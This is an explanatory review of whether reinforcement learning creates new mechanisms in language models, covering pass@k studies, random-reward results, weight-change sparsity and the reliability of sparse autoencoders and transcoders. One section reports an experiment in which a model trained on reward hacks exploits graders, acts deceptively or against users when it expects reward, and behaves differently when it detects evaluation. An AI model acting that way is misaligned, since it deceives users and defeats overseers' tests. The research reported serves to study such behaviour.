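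| Circuits | Goal-directed behaviour still depends on circuits that simulate characters | Some goal-directed behaviour bypasses those circuits | Current methods can't reliably tell these apart |

For models given only a small amount of RL, the first two accounts make the same prediction in almost every row, because many people who expect new mechanisms accept that light training mainly strengthens existing characters. They do not say where light training ends and heavy training begins, so they can easily discount a study that finds only reuse by saying the model had too little RL. Persona selection is similarly hard to refute if it allows any number of characters, each with its own trigger.

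The circuits row separates the accounts most clearly, but even a positive result there would leave part of the question open, because a route that bypasses the characters could still consist entirely of old parts with new connections. One version of the opposing view predicts that enough RL would produce this by merging pieces of several simulated characters into a single agent.

### A model trained to exploit its graders

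The accounts can be compared by how they explain a 2026 Anthropic experiment on reward hacks. A reward hack is a way of earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as changing a test instead of fixing the program it checks. Anthropic's researchers trained an early RL snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks to see what such training would do to a leading model. They called the result Hacker-Opus. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes what they observed.

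Hacker-Opus takes actions that it appears to expect will earn a high reward in the current episode (the task in front of it), even when they are harmful, deceptive, or clearly against what the user or developer wants. It also shows much more awareness of graders and evaluations. But it appears aligned when nothing suggests a reward or a grader, or when a well-behaved model would also take the rewarded action. The researchers saw no sign of classic emergent misalignment or of pursuing reward beyond the episode. When they used Hacker-Opus to monitor for reward hacks, it did not collude with copies of itself. It also did not seem aware of its own tendency to hack.

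The simplest form of persona selection explains this result poorly. If insecure code is evidence of a bad character, so is persistent cheating, and the model should have become worse in general. A supporter could answer that the model took the exploits to be what the graders wanted, which would make them weak evidence about its character. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why openly requesting insecure code prevents emergent misalignment. The Assistant would resemble a decent person who writes what the examiner wants during exams. A supporter of the router view could say that training taught the model to switch characters whenever it detects a grader. Both explanations fit the result, but it is hard to find a published prediction from either view that would have led the researchers to expect it.

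Those who expect mechanisms unlike any character can say that RL built a procedure for estimating what earns reward and acting on it, and that the old Assistant still determines the model's behavior when it doesn't detect a grader. They might add that the model's lack of awareness fits a process outside the Assistant, but this is weak support because people are often unaware of their own habits too. The result also counts against any version in which heavy training on rewards replaces the whole character. *AI 2027* could treat Hacker-Opus as an early stage at which "helpful" has come to mean "scores well" in graded settings, and would then predict that the change spreads with further training.

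The researchers observed the model's behaviour, and these explanations all predict roughly the same behaviour. They differ on what happens inside the model once it detects a grader. Under reuse, an existing connection between recognising a grader and pleasing it becomes stronger. Under recombination, an existing representation of graders starts to influence decisions it did not influence before. Under a new mechanism, some part of the model now estimates the reward for an action, which no part did before.

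Even a perfect comparison of Hacker-Opus with its starting point would not show whether parts such as a reward estimator came from pre-training. The starting point was an RL snapshot, so a reward estimator found there could have come from the base model or from the RL that Anthropic had already applied. Telling these apart would also require the base model.

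## What can test scores and weight changes show?

Test scores and weights are the easiest things to compare before and after RL, because researchers only need to run both models for the scores and have both checkpoints for the weights. Each comparison can rule out some claims about what RL did, but neither shows which circuit produced an answer.

### Rare successes and missing ones

A base model that fails a problem may be unable to solve it, or may solve it very seldom. Researchers try to separate these cases with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

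pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. With k = 1,024, pass@k is about 10%, so a researcher who samples 1,024 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, pass@k is about 0.1%, and if it can never succeed, pass@k is zero. In all three cases, the researcher would usually see 1,024 wrong answers. That result is good evidence only against success rates above about 0.3%, which would produce it less than 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million success, the researcher would need about three million attempts.

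RL can make such rare successes common without adding any ability. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 40% of the time. It completes all ten about once in 10,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in about 35% of attempts and is almost certain to solve it at least once in 16. The model would only have become more reliable at steps it could already do, but it would seem to have gained a new ability because the base model usually fails all of 1,024 attempts.

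### Do base models catch up?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their RL-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The models were several Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and the problems covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table shows one of their experiments, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

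| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two columns can move in opposite directions because pass@k with a large k counts problems that the model solves only rarely. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, and after RL it always solves one and never the other. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

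Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL helps models find solutions the base model could already produce. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Because a model can guess a number correctly, the researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. They also tested a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, and its pass@k stayed well above its base model's as k grew. So pass@k at large k can rise when training teaches methods the base model lacks.

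They make a stronger claim too, that the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's output distribution. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

For two AIME problems, the base model assigned the RL model's answers perplexities in the lower part of the range for its own answers. This shows that the RL answers as a whole were not unusually improbable under the base model, but perplexity averages over all tokens, so a decisive step could still have been very improbable. If one token in a 1,000-token answer had a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would raise the perplexity by less than 1%. RL could have taught the model that step while leaving the routine algebra unchanged.

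Yue and colleagues' sampling settings let the models choose each token only from the most likely ones that together had 95% of the probability. If "Wait" has a probability of 1% and more likely tokens make up the 95%, the model never writes it, no matter how many attempts it gets. This makes a base model's failures weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, though it doesn't explain why base models overtook RL models.

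Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in ProRL (2025). They argue that prolonged RL can let a model solve some problems it could not solve before even with extensive sampling, according to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The ProRL run lasted more than 3,000 steps and mixed mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, according to *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The run in the table lasted 450 steps and used only mathematics, so both results can be correct. But pass@256 fell as the shorter run went on, which suggests that more steps alone would not have reversed the result.

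The training method can also move the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near or beyond the base model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies RL. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Since the teacher supplied reasoning from outside, the result does not show that RL alone would have produced it.

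Very different circuits could produce these scores. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts may use the circuit that RL later strengthens, or it may reach the same answer by another method. An RL model that solves a problem its base model never solved may have no new circuit, as in the ten-step example.

### Studies that control the training data

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown pre-training data by training a small transformer from scratch on data they generated. The data are strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. For example, a rule linking b and dff lets the model expand b into dff or contract dff into b. Every step in the pre-training data applies one rule once.

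The researchers then used GRPO to train the model to contract a long string into a single target letter. They rewarded it for reaching the right letter in the required format, whether or not its steps followed the rules. They limited answers to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts.

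Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, they could check the model's steps, and they found that it had begun to merge them. For example, if one rule contracts ae to c and another contracts bc to a, then bae becomes bc and then a. The trained model wrote "a" directly after "bae". Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Later, the model also applied independent rules to different parts of a string in one step.

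A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, did less well. It samples answers, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. The model trained this way also took many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by showing that, with some simplifications, GRPO makes a feature of an answer more or less common depending on the sign of

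share of successful answers with the feature − share of failed answers with the feature

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it appears in 100% of the failures but only 50% of the successes. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the shortcut from the successful answer that contains it.

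Pre-training also affected what RL could build. The researchers prepared two sets of pre-training data with similar numbers of contractions, but in one set the contractions followed each other less often. RL produced far fewer merged steps in the model pre-trained on that set. The model apparently needed practice doing several contractions in a row before RL could merge them.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates, unrelated to circuits inside the model). Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. It could then solve 39 of 40 short problems but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It used the merged steps on new combinations of variable names,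 so it had not simply memorised strings. On 7 of 9 problems, it also correctly applied a simplification that training never required, but it failed all 11 times on another with a different structure.

These studies are better evidence for new behaviour than pass@k alone. The 32 unsolved problems only show that the small model's average success rate on them was probably below about 1 in 11,000, and the ten-step example shows how reuse could overcome such odds. But the researchers also found that the model wrote kinds of steps that its training data did not contain. They could not see how it computed these steps, and different computations could produce the same written step. The model might recombine two old rule circuits, contracting bae to bc in an early layer and bc to a in a later one. Or RL might have stored "bae becomes a" as a new association that uses neither old circuit.

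In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested whether RL could teach a pre-trained language model to combine functions it had already learned. They first used next-token training to teach the model a set of string-transforming functions, then applied RL. RL on single-function problems made the model better at those problems but did not teach it to combine functions, whereas RL on simple combinations also taught it to handle more complex ones. This skill carried over to a different task, provided the model had already learned that task's basic operations.

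Yuan and colleagues also argue that earlier studies found no new skills because they tested models on tasks where the base model already had a high pass@k. This explanation fits MATH-500, another of Yue and colleagues' tests, where Qwen2.5-7B reached 96.2% at k = 256 before RL. It fits the problems in the table less well, since the base model left about 31% of them unsolved.

Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pre-trained model, which may already have learned from text how to combine operations, so RL would have amplified an existing skill. Other researchers have found that RL needs a model that can already combine skills to some extent. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had all the skills it needed for problems with three to five parts, but RL did not improve its performance unless its supervised training had included two-part examples. In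 *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL without supervised practice in composition left accuracy below 3% on problems that combined four string functions. With that practice, accuracy was about 40% before RL and 50% after it.

GRPO's formula may reconcile these results. If a model combines the functions correctly once in 10,000 attempts and writes sixteen answers per problem, then 99.8% of the groups contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from them. Whether RL appears to create composition can therefore depend on how often the model already combines functions correctly by chance. The results could differ in this way without any difference in the kind of circuit that RL builds.

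### Elicitation and random rewards

Researchers can also measure how much a model had to learn from its training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a theoretical framework for deciding whether fine-tuning has surfaced a latent ability (elicitation) or taught a new one. A description length is the number of bits needed to write something down. Telling a model which of eight familiar answer styles to use takes three bits, while teaching it 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts takes about 1,000. If a large gain in performance requires little information from the training data, the model probably had most of the ability already.

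Such a measure shows how much the model learned, and a new circuit might require learning very little. For example, "If the total is wrong, start again" is a short rule. A model that already has a mismatch detector and a restart component could learn it through either reuse or recombination, and both might take only a few bits.

Random rewards are an extreme case because they contain no information about which answers are correct. Even so, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in "Spurious Rewards" that training with them improved Qwen2.5-Math models' scores on mathematics tests. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

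Random rewards should, on average, push each token's probability up as often as down. One proposed explanation for their consistent effect is GRPO's clipping, which limits changes in that probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, so only the lower limit can restrict it. A token with a probability of 10% can reach both limits. Clipping therefore tends to favour tokens that are already likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, this could strengthen an existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

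The model may also have memorised the test. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. If so, random rewards might have made the model recall memorised answers more often. Other researchers dispute both explanations, arguing that clipping has too little effect to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. They attribute the improvement to how strong the model already is.

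A later experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), removed the maths problems as well. Researchers used random rewards to train a checkpoint of OLMo-2 on prompts that gave an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of the problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Results differed sharply without the instruction. The model had no problems from which to learn new maths, so it is more likely that the instruction made it produce useful reasoning or the required answer format, and that some of the random updates reinforced that behaviour.

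Score gains from training on random rewards are strong evidence that RL can raise a score without teaching the skill the test is meant to measure. They don't show what became stronger in the model, or whether gains from correct rewards have the same cause. Much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500 could come from either recalling stored answers or reasoning in code, which would require different circuits.

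### How many weights change?

If RL only adjusts existing circuits, we might expect it to change few weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after RL, a term they use to include preference methods such as DPO. They report that RL typically left 70% to 95% of a model's weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights stayed the same after more than 8,000 steps of RL training.

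The changed weights were spread throughout the model, with a similar share in almost every weight matrix. The update to each matrix was nearly full-rank, so it could affect the matrix's output in almost every direction. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched or beat the originals on the tests and had almost the same weights. So the other weights did not need to change, but many of them may still belong to the circuits the model uses, because a circuit can gain a new function when only one of its connections changes.

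The small number of changes may be due more to the training text than to RL. Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 90% of the weights stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model itself had written, but only about 7% did after DPO on answers unlike the model's own. Making a model's typical answers more likely takes less adjustment than training it to imitate someone else's.

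The count of changed weights also depends on how computers store numbers. Many models use the 16-bit bfloat format, which keeps only 7 bits for the fractional part of a number. Near 0.01, the values this format can store are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight stored as 0.01001 has neighbours at about 0.00995 and 0.01007. If training adds 0.00002, the result rounds back to the old value. If training adds 0.00004, the weight moves to 0.01007. Just above 1, the gap is about 0.008, so even an update of 0.003 would be rounded away.

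Rounding after every update can therefore erase a long series of small changes. A hundred updates of 0.00001 add up to 0.001, but each would vanish if the computer rounded the weight every time. If the software kept a more precise copy and rounded only at the end, the stored weight would move by about sixteen steps. In either case, comparing the saved files shows how two released models differ, but may not show every update that training computed.

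Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gap between stored values depends on the size of the weight. For a weight of 0.0001, the fixed test counts a 10% change as no change, even though the format can easily store the difference. Zhu and colleagues used a relative test and found that RL left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. In the two ProRL checkpoints, more than 60% of the weights had changed, so "5% to 30%" does not describe RL in general.

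When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite other researchers who found that the sparsity mostly vanishes when the computer stores weights in 32 bits, with no gain in performance. But they don't think rounding fully explains the sparsity, because the training software they examined already keeps its running totals in 32 bits. In their account, RL consistently makes its visible changes in particular regions of a model's weight matrices, and rounding hides smaller changes elsewhere.

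To see what kind of change this is, they broke each weight matrix into the directions in which it has the strongest effects. RL barely rotated these directions or altered their strength, whereas SFT changed both much more. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT. Both methods changed the query and key weights most, but SFT made larger changes and also affected the MLPs in the middle layers more. Rajani and colleagues suspected that these MLP changes had damaged the model's factual knowledge, but when they tested this by freezing parts of the model during training, the results were inconclusive.

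Rajani and colleagues conclude, from evidence they call preliminary, that GRPO amplifies existing capabilities while SFT replaces old ones. The weight changes are consistent with this conclusion but also with recombination, because new query and key weights can connect a component to information it did not receive before.

### Small edits and large ones

A tiny edit can create such a connection if its parts work together. Suppose the mismatch detector from the arithmetic example raises or lowers each of the 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream by 0.5. A unit in a later MLP has one input weight for each of these numbers. If RL changes every one of those weights by 0.001, with the sign that matches the detector's pattern, the detector's effect on the unit's input grows by

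4,096 × 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 2

This may be enough to activate a unit that previously did not respond to the detector, even though RL would have changed only about 0.00005% of the model's weights, each by a small amount. If the same number of changes had the same sizes but random signs, their effects would mostly cancel, typically totaling around 0.03, and would not produce a useful connection.

Large weight changes can also have no effect. If someone doubles all of an attention head's key weights and halves all its query weights, the score between every query and key stays the same. The head reads from the same tokens as before, even though comparing the two checkpoints would show large changes in those weights. Training is unlikely to make this exact change, but parts of a real update can similarly cancel out or affect directions the model seldom uses.

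The location of a weight change is also weak evidence of its function. Zhu and colleagues found that different RL runs from the same model tend to change many of the same weights. They then rearranged the weights in some layers of Qwen3-4B without changing the model's computation, and trained it again. In those layers, the overlap with the weights that had changed in the original model fell to the level expected by chance. The shared locations therefore depended on how the weights happened to be arranged, and RL could make the same functional change through different weights in two equivalent models.

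## How accurately do current tools describe a single model?

Test scores and weight changes don't show what a model computes on the way to an answer. The most widely used tools for studying this describe the model's activations as a short list of features, then trace how the features affect one another. Researchers have found several ways such a description can be wrong even when it covers a single model and isn't used to compare two.

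### From activations to a graph

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on activations from one place in a model. In a typical example from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took activations from the residual stream at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B as it read 500 million tokens of web text. The SAE's encoder turns each activation x, a list of 2,304 numbers, into strengths z for 73,728 possible features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder assigns each feature a direction and adds the directions in proportion to their strengths, which gives a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

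loss = average over tokens of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the features' strengths weighted by λ. Some designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or have a language model do so.

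Because of the penalty, one feature can combine values that the model computes separately. Suppose the model computes a 3 and a 4 separately, giving the activation (3, 4). Two features, one along each axis, reconstruct it exactly with a penalty of 7λ. One feature along (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it exactly, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of only 5λ. If the two values often occur together in this proportion, the single feature gives a lower loss.

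An SAE describes what information is present at one place, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is also sparse, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features approximate the layer's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Anthropic introduced this design because several layers often strengthen the same concept in turn, which ordinary transcoders represent as a long chain of near-duplicate features.

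Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. They run the model, record its activations, and replace its MLPs with the transcoder. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also hold the attention patterns at their recorded values, which makes the effect of one feature on the input of a later one linear:

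edge from A to B = strength of A × effect of one unit of A on B's input

Finally, they remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the model's next token, and often group similar features by hand.

Each difference they added back appears in the graph as an error node, which affects later features but has no interpretation. If feature A contributes 1 to B's input and error nodes contribute 3, the graph leaves three quarters of that input unexplained. The graph also doesn't explain why an attention head read from one token and not another, because it treats attention patterns as fixed. This omission matters for research on RL because Rajani and colleagues found that GRPO changed the query and key weights, which determine those patterns, more than any others.

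A graph with error nodes always reproduces the model's output on its own prompt, so that agreement doesn't show that the graph is faithful to the model. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing papers include a harder test, in which the transcoder replaces the MLPs without any correction. In that test, a replacement model built with the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. That is a modest score for a replacement model, and it measures only outputs. The researchers also estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

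### The right output from the wrong steps

A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately while computing it in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example simple enough to check by hand. The model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so one unit handles each sign. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it recovered almost exactly these units. He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognises p and writes out the whole answer at once:

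contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here λ and b are learned numbers. When the input x is p, p·x is 3. If λ is 1 and b is 2, the ReLU then gives 1 and the feature correctly outputs p. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because one feature replaces three. The original model has no special unit for p, so the transcoder has memorised p although the model did not.

A small change to the input shows the difference. If the second number drops from 1 to 0.8, the real model lowers only the second output. The memorised feature also falls to 0.8 and, unless other features compensate, lowers the first three outputs together. Olah therefore added a loss term that penalises differences between the model and the transcoder in how each output responds to small changes in each input. This removed the memorised feature, though some of the others remained slightly distorted. He warns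 that a transcoder could learn to reduce the new penalty without becoming more faithful to the model, and that a perfect match may be undesirable in real models, where many features share the same neurons. He describes the note as preliminary.

The false feature resulted from a recurring input in the transcoder's training data combined with pressure to be sparse. Reasoning models repeat stock phrases such as "Let me check that", so a transcoder trained on their answers could plausibly meet both conditions.

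Olah thinks the damage has a limit for ordinary transcoders. Each has to predict the real residual stream after a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a different algorithm. CLTs loosen this constraint because an early feature can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example with a two-layer model whose weights the researchers set themselves. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and it has to determine whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

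e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is +1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If c and d differ too, the four values add up to 2 and i is 1. If c and d are equal, the total is 1 and i is 0. The second layer therefore depends on the results of the first.

The CLT reconstructed every value for all 16 possible inputs, but with enough sparsity pressure it used no second-layer features. Four first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and wrote the final result directly. Four more detected a matching pair and cancelled the rest. A graph based on this CLT would show a lookup table, but the real model calculates the answer in two steps, and cutting the link between its layers destroys the answer. Separate transcoders for the two layers also reconstructed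 every value, and they recovered both steps.

The shortcut reduces the penalty, which in a common version depends on the combined length of all the directions in which a feature writes. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would have a total of 4. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving work into early features, even when the model does that work later.

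The researchers found signs of the same tendency in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the CLT's explanation, the model looks up a memorised text. The per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, with a small correction for the licence. Steering those verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

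That favours the second account, though the researchers concede that nobody knows the true circuit and the CLT could be right in this case. They suggest applying a separate penalty for each layer or limiting how far a feature can write. One practitioner tried the separate penalties on a Qwen3 model and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

This error would be serious in the arithmetic example from the first section. There, a wrong total leads to "Wait" through a mismatch detector, and all three hypotheses about RL concern that intermediate step. A CLT that skipped it would show the digits leading straight to "Wait".

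### Many explanations that fit

Better transcoders would not help if several mechanisms passed every available test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accept either.

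Researchers ran every subnetwork of a network with six hidden neurons on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of the 85, they counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found about 536 on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each match with activation patching, checking whether the network's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 matches with perfect scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

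Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

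These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different neurons, so many of the 85 circuits may differ only in a redundant part. Language models also learn many tasks at once, which may allow fewer alternative explanations. But both algorithms passed the patching test regardless of how explanations are counted. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. They also found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

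For many uses, it is reasonable to accept an explanation that isn't unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This standard doesn't help much with the dispute about RL, because that dispute is over which of several mechanisms a model has.

### Circuits and features that change between runs

Even with a fixed model and method, the circuit researchers find can depend on which prompts they use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this for attribution patching and its variants, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For each task, they drew 100 samples from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit with each sample. They then compared every two circuits using the same overlap measure as Kong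 and colleagues, the share of all edges in either circuit that appear in both.

When the original prompts were resampled, the overlap averaged 0.561 across the models and tasks. At that level, two circuits of 1,000 edges each would share about 720. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased ones. Oddly, resampling the original prompts reduced the overlap more than writing new ones did. This may be because a sample with repeats contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, so it is effectively smaller.

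Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When the researchers patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect, the variation often exceeded the average. Suppose an edge has an average effect of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Over 100 prompts, the measured average will typically be off by about 0.1. If the cutoff for including an edge in the circuit is 0.95, this edge will fall below it in roughly three samples out of ten, even though the model has not changed.

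The method's settings made an even larger difference. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, on the task of naming a later year, one group of settings produced a circuit of 10 edges and another produced a circuit of 28, with only three edges in common. One circuit disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts and the other on 19%, so a researcher who checked only the outputs would have had almost no reason to prefer either.

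Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They note that their measure treats all edges alike, so a circuit with low overlap could still have a stable core if most of the changes are among less important edges. They tested only simple, tightly controlled tasks and don't know how circuits would vary in open-ended reasoning. Kong and colleagues found an overlap of 0.290 between a model and its converted version, which is hard to judge without knowing how much each model's own circuit varies across resamples.

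SAEs have a comparable problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Designs that use the L1 penalty in the loss above were more consistent than the newer TopK design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not count as a complete list of the features that the model uses.

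A later study suggests that the disagreement is less damaging than it looks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar one in a new SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

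Many unstable features also came from the same small region of activation space, which different SAEs divided differently. On a flat map, for instance, one SAE might use north and east as its directions and another might use northeast and northwest. Comparing their feature lists would suggest a complete change, even though both pairs of directions cover the same plane. A claim that RL produced a new direction is therefore weaker than a claim that it produced a new subspace.

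### Convincing features from random numbers

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its reconstruction error and by whether people can interpret its features. To test whether these measures show that an SAE has found the right features, Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much rarer than others, as in real text. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance in these activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

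The failure depends partly on the design. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, a closely related design, recovered 3 of the 3,200. In this test, the number of features and the number active at once both matched the true values. No researcher could arrange that for a real language model.

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues used four standard tests to compare fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose learning they had restricted. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in some of the restricted SAEs and fixed the encoder in others. In a third version, they let each decoder direction move no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting point.

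| Test | Handicapped SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well written labels match the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single features track known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely editing features changes the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Training could still adjust whichever part of the handicapped SAEs the researchers had left free, and 37 degrees leaves a lot of room for adjustment, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. But a researcher who cites an explained variance of 0.85 and sensible labels as proof that an SAE found the model's own features has to explain why a partly random SAE does nearly as well.

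*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) to SAEs trained on copies of those models with randomized weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained originals. When the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random noise, the scores fell to near chance.

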